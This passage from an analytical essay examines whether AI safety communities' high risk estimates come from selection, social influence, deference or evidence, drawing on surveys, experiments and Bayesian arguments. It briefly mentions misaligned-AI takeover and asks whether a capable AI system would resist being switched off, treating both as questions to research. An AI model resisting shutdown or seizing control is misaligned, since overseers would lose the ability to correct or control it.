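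The frightening article raised risk ratings the most, even though readers found it less credible and all three versions made the same basic claim. This suggests that people respond to more than the quality of the case. But there was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could be responsible, and Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect" and says it tested too many things. If tone can affect strangers this way, it can presumably also affect people who share a house in Berkeley.

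Subtler wording seems to matter less. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing AI systems in human terms, such as saying they "think" and "make decisions", made little or no difference to readers' views. To check that reading could change views at all, the researchers gave 97 other Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as clearly more negative and had less faith in safety testing.

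Hou and colleagues' result was inconclusive for the belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is the belief closest to an AI risk estimate. They used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a modest change hard to detect. They also changed the statements about safety testing, so that result is less secure than the one on society, where the question stayed the same. Together with the spillover in the first Hoes and Gilardi study, the inconclusive result on control hints that a single warning changes how people feel about AI more readily than it changes what they expect AI to do.

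None of these experiments reports a later follow-up, so they measure what people say with the text still fresh in their minds.

### From readers to members

The small average effects don't count against the idea that arguments brought people into the networks, because a movement doesn't recruit average readers. Suppose 10,000 people read an essay on AI risk, and it leaves 9,900 of them with a risk estimate of 2% but moves the other 100 from 2% to 30%. The average rises by 0.28 percentage points, which no experiment described here could detect. Yet the essay has produced 100 very worried people, more than attend many AI safety events, and they are the ones who will look for others who feel the same.

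In that example, influence and selection occur in the same event, because the essay changed 100 minds and something about those 100 people determined whose minds it would change. Some campaigners think this happened to them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans choose which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about existential risk came last of six themes, well behind jobs and children. This measures which messages appeal to people, not what they believe, and the researchers want campaigns to move away from talk of extinction. But they write of the AI safety community, to which they belong, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger." They suspect that its members are unusual in being able to dwell on such a message without pushing it away.

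If so, an experiment on the public will always understate how much the arguments affected people who are now members, and an experiment on members comes too late. The best subjects would be people with the relevant disposition who haven't yet met the arguments. The Harvard newcomers come closest here, and 60% of them moved up within about an hour. But they started at around 50%, so they are better evidence of how worried people become more worried than of how unworried people become worried.

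Even a strong and lasting effect in such people would show only that arguments could have produced the networks' estimates, not that they did, because the same people would also have made friends who worry about AI risk and perhaps taken paid work on it. A weak effect wouldn't rule out social influence in the networks either, because five headlines, like the forecasters' scheduled calls, are a poor substitute for working with people one trusts.

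Repetition may be the most important difference between these experiments and everyday social influence. If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines lasted and added up, anyone who had followed the news since 2023 would now be at the top of the scale, and most people aren't. So either the effect fades or people stop responding. If it fades, someone who hears the case once will drift back to their earlier view, but hearing it every week at work may prevent that. Researchers could test this cheaply by sending one group a single article and another group an article a week for several months, then asking both groups the same question six months after the last article.

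## Deference, recruitment and members' own accounts

The persuasion experiments measured the effect of arguments presented by strangers. Inside the networks, people also take estimates from colleagues whose judgement they trust, sometimes without examining the reasoning. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will match or surpass humans).

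Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy and the main source of a well-known forecast based on comparisons with biological brains. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, all well ahead of the remaining names. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions, so the five other people respondents trusted most represented about three schools of thought.

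Anyone who saw the forum post could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not resemble other members. The survey shows whom some members trusted on AI timelines, which is a related but separate question from risk. Someone can expect human-level AI within five years and also expect it to go well, and timeline and risk forecasts were only weakly related at the 2026 summit of safety leaders.

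Many respondents named themselves, which seems to count against heavy deference, but some commenters doubted those answers because members admire people who have worked out their own views. One commenter, who had probably given that answer, later decided that their "view" was largely confusion, distrust of other people's methods and beliefs picked up from friends. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced it more than the commenter thought the methods behind them justified. Another commenter was surprised at how few respondents deferred to AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers. On this question, members seem to have trusted one another more than the wider field.

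### How a few estimates become many

The post that recruited for the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suggested that a community's apparently separate forecasts might all come from about ten people, and that the same could be true of p(doom) estimates.

1. Two researchers spend months on the question and publish AI risk estimates of 10% and 40%.
2. Ten busy readers combine the two numbers. One trusts both researchers equally and settles on 25%. Another trusts the second researcher three times as much and arrives at 32.5%.
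3. Ninety newcomers each ask three of those readers and take the average, without asking where the numbers came from.
4. A pollster questions all 102 people and records a wide variety of answers between 10% and 40%.

Only two of the 102 have analysed the problem. If the second researcher raises their estimate from 40% to 60%, the reader at 25% moves to 35%, the one at 32.5% moves to 47.5%, and the newcomers follow. The next poll will show the community growing more worried, although only one person has examined anything new.

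Averaging also narrows the range of estimates, which doesn't fit the networks well, since answers at the 2026 summit ran from 5% to 95%. Deference could still produce that spread if each member adopted one favourite authority's estimate, because the authorities disagree. A researcher could test this by asking members whom they trust, waiting until one of those authorities publicly changes an estimate, and checking whether the members who trust that authority change theirs more than other members do.

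The organisers didn't count being convinced by an argument as deference. One commenter on the recruiting post thought this distinction often doesn't hold in practice. A listener who hears "AI is N years away" followed by technical reasons may feel persuaded by the reasons but actually be using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The listener also hears a filtered set of reasons, because a speaker who believes in short timelines may never have learned the best counterarguments.

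Another commenter described deferring to Yudkowsky on whether AI is dangerous. On reading his essays in 2014 and 2015, this person thought the case made sense but mostly relied on his judgement, because he seemed so much smarter on such matters. The reader seems to have needed both the argument and Yudkowsky's reputation, so it is hard to say which one changed their mind.

Deference can also spread good information. A third commenter remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they cited clever friends, and the friends cited other clever people and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning, but the prediction came true about a year later. Hassabis presumably knew something that outsiders did not. If so, deference extended the benefit of shared exposure to people who had never seen the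 evidence.

### What members think their peers believe

People can conform only to the consensus they perceive, and they may misperceive it. In spring 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed roughly 125 alignment researchers about their own views and what they thought the alignment community believed. They asked roughly 250 effective altruists similar questions (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024).

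Respondents in both groups thought their communities' views were more dramatic than their own. The effective altruists rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 as a promising cause, but predicted that their community would rate it 4.43. About a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on the long-term future, but the group's predictions implied that more than 40% would. Most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but thought their colleagues did.

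This kind of mistake could sustain itself. A researcher who believes that everyone else expects such AI very soon may keep quiet about expecting it later, and that silence would leave colleagues with the same false impression. Newcomers would then hear a more alarming consensus than actually exists. However, the respondents' private answers still differed from the views they attributed to others. Pressure to conform may therefore affect what members say more than what they think, at least once they have formed an opinion.

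The effective altruists may not have misjudged their movement's views. An analyst of the much larger EA Survey objected that people who work for the movement's organisations do put AI risk and biosecurity above other causes. If so, the 250 volunteers predicted the movement's views fairly well but were themselves unusual. The wording also differed, and "promising" might describe a young cause better than an established one. Berg and colleagues asked about causes and timelines instead of risk estimates, and the alignment researchers were also volunteers.

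Members have sometimes made the opposite mistake. For example, one member's guess at the median response to Bensinger's 2021 survey was far too low. Someone who believed that guess and was eager to fit in would have felt pressure to lower their own estimate.

Open disagreement is also common among established researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews from March 2023 to February 2024 in which the interviewer asked specialists to reason for themselves rather than defer to others. According to *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, many of the 17 specialists held traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more disagreement with these views than expected.

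Berg and colleagues also found that both groups scored higher than a general-population sample on neuroticism, a personality trait that includes sensitivity to negative emotion. This may partly reflect self-selection, if people who feel threats more strongly are more likely to take up the subject of AI risk, but thinking about catastrophe every day could also raise someone's score.

One reader who explored the published data found that about 55% of the alignment researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or drastically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. This is the reverse of what one might expect if worry simply grew with experience in the field, but published researchers may have more to lose from a pause, and a person can oppose a pause while thinking the risk is high.

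### Recruitment at universities

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues consider this path close to a real and common one. They argue that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on their work, warns that the community's reliance on trust and reputation risks "monoculture", and proposes rules that would let outsiders check its claims.

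In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that recruits tended to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and to have read the same few books by Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Their shared background suggests selection, but the shared reading could have contributed to their views or resulted from interests they already had.

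In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed also described repeatedly meeting people in the movement's T-shirts and other merchandise who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." These people are relevant to social influence because they joined for company and could acquire the beliefs later. Ahmed didn't say how many had. Ahmed is an open critic who thinks policymakers have given in to "manufactured urgency" about AI safety.

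By 2023 the networks were spending heavily on students. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post story that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News, reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing a supply of people to work on the threat from AI. Undergraduate leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. Kairos, which advises and funds such groups, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million, according to a forum listing under *Building the field of AI safety*.

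Gabriel Mukobi, who helped to start Stanford's group, cared mostly about farm animals when he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, and he found the idea hard to believe. He then joined the university's effective altruism club, and by 2022 progress in AI had made the warnings seem prescient. His story has elements of all three explanations. There was self-selection, because he was an idealist who chose to join the club, social influence, because the club took the danger seriously, and evidence, because AI had visibly improved.

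Mukobi published a plan to recruit students widely and then "funnel" the most promising into the field. To protect its reputation, the group would not approach "unaligned AI professors", which excluded some of the people best able to dispute its arguments. In an invitation to a seminar, Mukobi warned of human extinction but did not mention effective altruism. Ahmed describes members advising one another on forums to play down their connections to the movement.

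When told that some people consider the movement cultish, Mukobi said he understood the concern. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation funded this work partly because others were neglecting risks that seemed speculative, as they had once neglected pandemics. In *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a member of the foundation's staff added that emerging technologies could threaten billions of lives and that it was encouraging to see students engage seriously with the problem. Both replies defend the recruitment without denying that it changes minds, and persuading students of the danger is a public service if the danger is real.

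Stanford also provides evidence that neither money nor shared information is enough to explain who worries about AI. When Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, helped to create a course on human extinction in 2018, he expected students to care about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Four years before Mukobi's group existed, some were already more concerned that AI would destroy humanity. Edwards taught the course with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, so both taught the same material to the same students. Luby came to find the arguments persuasive, while Edwards still considered climate change the greater threat in 2023.

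Recruiters' manner may matter as well as their arguments. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* quotes a 2014 blog post by Kuhn, then co-president of Harvard's effective altruism group. Kuhn described making the mistake of letting people see that the group seemed crazy even to its leader. After that, Kuhn wrote, there was no hope of convincing them to get involved.

### What recruits remember

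The best figures on recruitment come from the main funder. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 survey by the grantmaking team at what is now Coefficient Giving. The survey covered 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They named the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from.

| Influence | Share who named it |
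|---|---|
| Any programme or organisation the team was funding | 60% |
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |

These answers concern careers, and a person who had always been worried about AI might have needed a university group only to learn that the work existed. The survey also reached only people for whom recruitment had worked. If a group changed the plans of one student in fifty, nearly everyone it recruited would still mention it, and the survey would miss the other forty-nine.

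Asya adds eight short life stories, which show more variety than the percentages. Max decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and had to go well, before he knew anyone worked on the problem. Adam had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but far off, but he became convinced it was urgent while language models were improving and he was making most of his close friends in Harvard's AI safety group. Catherine grew interested through arguments with friends at Oxford, and Aric left a workshop in 2022 persuaded that AI safety was "a big deal". Ryan moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then, after reading Ord's *The Precipice*, to AI.

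Max's story is close to pure selection, and Aric's to pure influence. A funder chose these eight success stories to illustrate the value of its grants, so they can't show which is more common, but they make it hard to argue that either one accounts for everybody.

### Friends, jobs and status in Berkeley

Once recruits arrive in the Bay Area, their work and private lives often overlap. Transformer reports that some researchers in these circles live with, date and socialise online with only one another. They therefore hear the same views constantly, unlike participants in the persuasion experiments.

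In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people there, most of them involved in AI alignment, what they found hard to think or say. *The Seeker's Game* retells the experiences of about ten of them under invented names. "Fang" wanted to ask whether the movement was doing harm, but most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it and he feared they would drift away if he left. He noticed himself avoiding the question and had started looking for friends elsewhere. "Hamlet" kept quiet because he feared losing mentors and collaborators if he asked a stupid question.

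Fear of losing friends should reduce attrition by keeping doubters in the networks. They would then lower the average estimate, unless the fear also changed their minds or kept them from answering honestly.

"Aaron", a former organiser of a local group, had received discussion guides with the conclusions already filled in. He took this as a hint to steer conversations towards those conclusions, and regretted doing so. By the time the stories appeared, he no longer endorsed his account and Hamlet agreed less with his own, but Fang stood by his.

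"Antony" found very high estimates of doom so oppressive that his mind kept turning away from them, which would tend to keep his own estimate down. "Romeo", newly arrived for a training programme, felt that he had come home after years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived. He was already concerned when he arrived, so the group had little left to change in his view. The author chose some stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, so counting them would not show how common each kind of experience is.

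Jobs and prestige are a poor explanation for the earliest members' worry. When Open Philanthropy began to prioritise AI risk in 2016, Karnofsky wrote that people had little money or status to gain from working on it, so those who entered the field then were probably sincere. The motives of recent recruits are harder to infer. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. An ambitious student today could want a place there for the same reasons they would want a job at Google, and could find it useful to sound worried.

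### Worry outside the networks

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, publicly voiced alarm about AI in 2023. Neither needed the social networks around AI risk for a career or a circle of friends. In March Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, and in May Hinton left Google to speak freely.

Both men gave reasons based on the technology. Hinton said he had thought it would take at least 30 to 50 years for AI to become smarter than people, but no longer thought so. He had also concluded that digital minds have an advantage over brains, because many copies of a model can learn different things and share them instantly. Bengio said the abilities of ChatGPT and its successor had led him to expect human-level AI much sooner, perhaps within 5 to 20 years.

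Hinton and Bengio's cases are good evidence that a person can become worried without joining the networks, but not that the technology alone alarms experts. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and dismissed the fear of extinction. Most researchers didn't follow Hinton and Bengio either, since the median risk estimate in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Others had also spent two decades developing and publicising the argument that smarter machines could be dangerous before the two men reached their conclusions. New evidence about the speed of progress may have alarmed them partly because they already knew that argument.

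Ahmed noticed something similar among less famous people. After ChatGPT came out, many sceptics on the fringes of the networks suddenly became very concerned. They had already heard the arguments and knew some of the people in the networks, so one impressive product may have been enough to change their minds. This would help to explain why ChatGPT's release had little visible effect on the typical researcher.

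Others could then defer to Hinton and Bengio as authorities. After Bengio signed the letter, Mukobi emailed Stanford students links to recent warnings about AI, and after Hinton's resignation he heard students discussing AI safety in the computer science building. Qureshi, summarising a 2026 conversation with the writer Jasmine Sun about status in Silicon Valley, credits pioneers such as Hinton with helping to protect the standing of technical safety work. Hinton's and Bengio's conversions, which began outside the networks, have probably made it easier for people inside them to recruit.

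### People who left or changed their minds

Émile Torres spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, and is now one of its fiercest critics. Torres told Hendrix that the movement's vision of the future is "a kind of tyranny" devised by a narrow elite, and that its warnings about superintelligence helped start the race to build it. These are mainly objections to the movement's values. A survey that used membership to measure belief in AI risk could therefore misclassify Torres as a sceptic, and could also misclassify some people who stay as believers.

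When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Fortune (2026) reported had received more than 100 million views. Fortune also noted that more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. The date of the resignation doesn't show when Coxon came to believe the warning. Coxon may have become more worried shortly before leaving, or may have held the same estimate of the risk for years and finally lost patience.

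Changes of mind that go against the local consensus would be better evidence of whether members think for themselves. Most of the safety researchers surveyed in 2020 said they had become less convinced by Bostrom's original scenario, but they had found other ways AI could lead to disaster. One commenter on the 2022 recruiting post had moved towards later timelines because of the researcher Matthew Barnett, and towards earlier ones because of Yudkowsky and others. People like these do revise their views in both directions, though here too they were following other people's opinions.

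### Whether people know why they are worried

Nearly all of this evidence depends on people's explanations of themselves, which probably overstate the influence of arguments and understate that of friends. "Richard", another of the Berkeley interviewees, noticed that people he asked about their life decisions gave reasons of principle and seemed to play down social ones. Members of communities that prize clear thinking have a particular motive to do this, because being persuaded by arguments sounds more respectable than adopting the beliefs of people they like.

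Critics' explanations deserve the same suspicion. Someone who has left a movement may remember manipulation where there was only enthusiasm. Aaron changed his mind about his own story, which shows how much such a memory can change within months.

People can report events more reliably than causes. Marius, another of Asya's eight, can reliably report that someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and that he later trained in machine learning to prepare for safety work. But he can't observe what would have happened if nobody had given him the book. He might have found it a year later, or become a cognitive scientist with no opinion about AI.

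Researchers could use written records to correct some of these memories. Members of the networks have been posting probability estimates on public forums for well over a decade, often under their own names. A researcher could collect each person's earliest dated estimates, ask them what they remember believing at the time and why their views changed, and see how often their memories match the estimates.

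## What selection and influence do to the weight of agreement

An outsider who learns that 59 AI safety leaders gave a median risk estimate of 25% has to decide how far to raise their own. That depends on how surprising the leaders' agreement would be if the case for high risk were wrong. Bayes' theorem puts this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the agreement if the case is sound ÷ chance of the agreement if it is unsound)

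"Sound" here means that a careful judge who had heard everything on both sides would also give a high estimate. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. An outsider who starts at 50% should move to 80% if the ratio is 4, but stay at 50% if it is 1, however many people agree.

### Selection and the missing denominator

If people join the networks because they already agree, their agreement is almost as likely when the view is false as when it is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. So many people have heard that AI might end humanity that some would believe it even if the case were bad, and the networks bring those people together. The number of members is therefore weak evidence of whether the case is good. The share persuaded among everyone who examined the arguments would be much better evidence.

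Suppose a sound case persuades 40% of the people who examine it and an unsound one persuades 10%. Learning that one of these people was persuaded then multiplies the odds that the case is sound by 4 (40 ÷ 10), and learning that one was not persuaded multiplies them by two-thirds (60 ÷ 90). An outsider meets four believers who made up their minds separately.

| People who examined the case | Believers | What the result favours |
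|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | A sound case, by 22 to 1 |
| 18 | 4 | Neither |
| 40 | 4 | An unsound case, by about 8,500 to 1 |

The outsider would hear the same four people say the same things in every row. For AI risk, nobody has counted the people who examined the case and were not persuaded. Gates's interviews with researchers who had not sought out the arguments come closest, and more than half of those researchers called the first argument valid. But someone can accept that AI systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and still put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. The 40% and 10% are also guesses, because nobody knows how many people a bad argument for AI risk would persuade.

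People who accept the arguments also find it hard to see how many others dropped out along the way. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's explanation. People who find the first round of arguments weak drop out. The others raise objections, hear a second round in reply, and so on. Suppose there are five rounds and 70% of listeners accept each one, whether or not the conclusion is true. Of 1,000 people who start, 240 reach the last round and 168 accept it. Believers can truthfully report that 70% of those who heard the whole case agree, although only 17% of those who started do.

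The 832 sceptics outnumber the believers five to one, but they are split among five objections, and 70% of the people who considered each objection rejected it. Believers can therefore feel very secure. A commenter added that a weak or abrasive opening makes the later rounds look stronger, because the people most likely to object have already left. Advance-fee fraud works similarly, because only the most credulous people reply to an implausible story.

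Another commenter had become more worried partly because the critics they read over several years seemed not to understand the main points. Bad criticism is evidence for an idea only if sound ideas attract more of it than unsound ones do. A comment under *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* argues instead that critics make poor objections to new ideas whether or not the ideas are sound. Groups then learn to ignore critics, which makes selection stronger.

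### Sempere's argument and the replies

Sempere argued in 2023 that selection also affects which arguments people find and pass on. In one reader's example, believers have 50 pieces of evidence and a doubtful newcomer has 20, so the newcomer loses the debate. There might be 100 pieces of evidence against the conclusion, but no group has spent years collecting them, and each newcomer's share is lost when they move on to something else. Sempere concluded that estimates that put the risk at 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong, but still treated AI risk as important.

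A MIRI employee replied that a lopsided search for arguments matters a great deal when only ten have been found, but very little by the thousandth. People have debated AI risk for decades, and anyone can look up the main objections. The employee had also published a long list of reasons to be less worried, which a one-sided campaigner would be unlikely to do. Sempere answered that honest individuals can produce a lopsided literature without conspiring.

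The employee also objected that, under this argument, nobody could make a credible case for high risk, because people who mostly give reasons for worry must be filtering the evidence, and people who give both sides equally can't really be worried. Sempere responded that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still count, and that only vague arguments would lose most of their force. This distinction seems fair, although the two sides disagree about which arguments are vague.

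Sempere's argument is weaker against moderate estimates. One employee of 80,000 Hours found the case for a higher number persuasive but lowered their estimate to around 5% because of similar worries about the Bay Area. If the right correction is to divide the odds by four, 80% becomes 50% and 5% becomes 1.3%. But if the 5% already includes the correction, applying it again counts the same doubt twice. The correction also matters less in practice for moderates, because even a 1.3% chance of catastrophe would justify a good deal of safety work.

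### Deference and the effective number of opinions

Averaging many estimates works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Errors that people have copied from the same source don't cancel. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that *n* related ones are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For the 59 leaders, a ρ of 0.05 gives 59 ÷ 3.9, or about 15 independent opinions, and a ρ of 0.3 gives 59 ÷ 18.4, or about 3. Both values are assumptions, since nobody has measured ρ for AI risk estimates.

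*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models people voting on a question with a right answer, where each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader who is exactly as competent as they are. The correlation between two voters is then the square of the chance that a voter copies. Risk estimates aren't votes, but the model gives a rough idea of how much copying these values of ρ imply.

| ρ | Chance of copying the leader | 59 people are worth | 2,778 people are worth |
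|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 2,778 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 15 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 55% | 3 | 3 |

The last column uses the size of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. When errors are correlated, extra respondents soon add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such ceilings "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out that, in the extreme case, any number of exact copies of an expert are no more accurate than the original.

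Deferring to several leaders weakens the evidence from agreement less than deferring to one. If people copy 55% of the time but divide evenly among three leaders whose errors are unrelated, ρ falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the 59 people's views carry about as much weight as 9 independent ones. The deference survey of forum users suggested roughly three schools of thought on AI timelines. The schools' errors are probably related, though, because their leading figures read and talk to one another.

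The wide range of answers at the summit doesn't show that ρ is low. If a careful judge would say 2%, answers scattered between 5% and 95% are all too high. To measure ρ, a researcher needs many questions with known answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put 529 such questions, all asking for rough numerical estimates, to 15 small language models. They found that two answers from the same model typically had errors correlated at about 0.9, which made 30 answers worth 1.1 independent ones. Three rounds of debate cut the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the error that team members shared unchanged.

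People differ from one another far more than repeated answers from one model do. But *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see one another's, and that the group's accuracy can fall. A network that reaches consensus through discussion may therefore look more reliable without becoming so. Members' past forecasts about AI progress could provide a first estimate of ρ, although their errors about next year's models might be less correlated than their errors about extinction.

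If the organisers had invited people partly for being worried about AI, the summit's median wouldn't be trustworthy even with a ρ of zero, because averaging removes scatter but not a bias in who was invited.

### Good arguments and shared evidence

Agreement keeps more of its weight if members persuade one another by argument and check the arguments themselves. Suppose a member publishes an argument that may contain a subtle flaw, and each member who checks it has a 30% chance of spotting the flaw. If ten members check it separately, a flaw would escape all of them less than 3% of the time, so their agreement is about 35 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is flawed. If one member checks it and the other nine trust that member, a flaw would escape 70% of the time. Agreement is then only 1.4 times as likely if the argument is sound, though a survey would find ten people agreeing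 in both cases.

The 35 to 1 figure also holds only if readers who find a flaw stay and say so. If they quietly leave, an outsider will always find a group of satisfied readers, and again won't know how many readers there were to begin with. Separate checking is also worth little if all ten readers trained the same way and tend to miss the same kinds of flaw.

Agreement based on shared evidence can still be informative. Fifty-nine people who read the same thermometer know no more about the temperature than one of them does, but one reading is enough if the thermometer is accurate. If AI company staff are worried because of what unreleased models do in tests, an outsider who can't see the tests has good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. How far they raise it should depend on the quality of the tests and hardly at all on the number of worried staff. The outsider would also want to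 know whether unworried colleagues had seen the same results.

### The same test for sceptics

Many people who put the risk near zero would probably be just as unworried if the risk were high. A researcher who finds the idea of AI risk absurd seldom reads the literature on it, and may take a job building AI among colleagues who made the same choice. Researchers who become worried sometimes move into AI safety, where observers count them as part of its networks. If 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried and half of them move, the worried share of those who remain falls from 10% to 5.3%, although nobody has become less worried.

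The MIRI employee thought the most important selection effect favoured low estimates. Machine learning researchers are the experts most people would consult, they greatly outnumber safety researchers, and they have social and financial reasons not to call their own work dangerous. The employee said pessimism didn't bring MIRI money in its early years either, because its first big donor, Peter Thiel, had liked its optimism about technology and stopped giving when it became too pessimistic. The employee conceded that effective altruists now have reasons to hold medium-sized estimates, because their main funders are worried about AI too.

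Some low survey answers may reflect no real judgement. One forum user suggested that many machine learning researchers distrust abstract arguments so much that they never seriously consider extinction, and so have no settled probability for it. That distrust could be wise, but if they would give a pollster the same small number whether the risk were high or low, the number has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the risk.

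Rules about whom to trust can also hide selection. Another forum user listened mainly to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures, and couldn't name any who put the risk below 10%. A critic replied that someone who thinks tax policy is a poor use of their time will never show any skill at it, so a tax enthusiast using the same rule could always ignore their opinion. A sceptic who trusts only people now building large AI systems makes a similar mistake, because some of the builders who became worried have left.

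The formula for correlated opinions also applies to sceptics. Superforecasters share a forum and a way of thinking, and if their errors were also correlated at ρ = 0.3, the 89 in the 2022 tournament would be worth about 3 independent opinions. An outsider who discounts the safety leaders' 25% for selection and deference but takes the superforecasters' 0.38% at face value has checked only one of the two groups for these effects.

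### Judging the arguments themselves

Someone who put the risk at 3% before hearing of the networks, and who decides that selection entirely explains their agreement, should give that agreement no weight and return to 3%. Going lower would count the agreement as evidence against the networks' view, which would require a reason to think that such networks form more readily around false claims than around true ones.

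Selection and influence also leave the strength of the arguments unchanged. Whether developers can give an AI system the goals they intend, and whether a capable system would resist being switched off, doesn't depend on social ties in Berkeley. Researchers can partly test both questions on existing systems, and the more they can test, the less it matters how anyone came to believe the answer. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one participant made this point with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which has so much experimental support that the habits of the physicists who believe it are irrelevant.

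The later steps of the case for extinction risk from AI rest on judgement, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. An outsider who ignores how many people are in each camp still has to weigh arguments that one camp has refined for two decades against objections that mostly come from people who have spent little time on the subject. The critics most worth reading are the few who have studied the case for years and remain unpersuaded, because they have heard replies that a newcomer hasn't.
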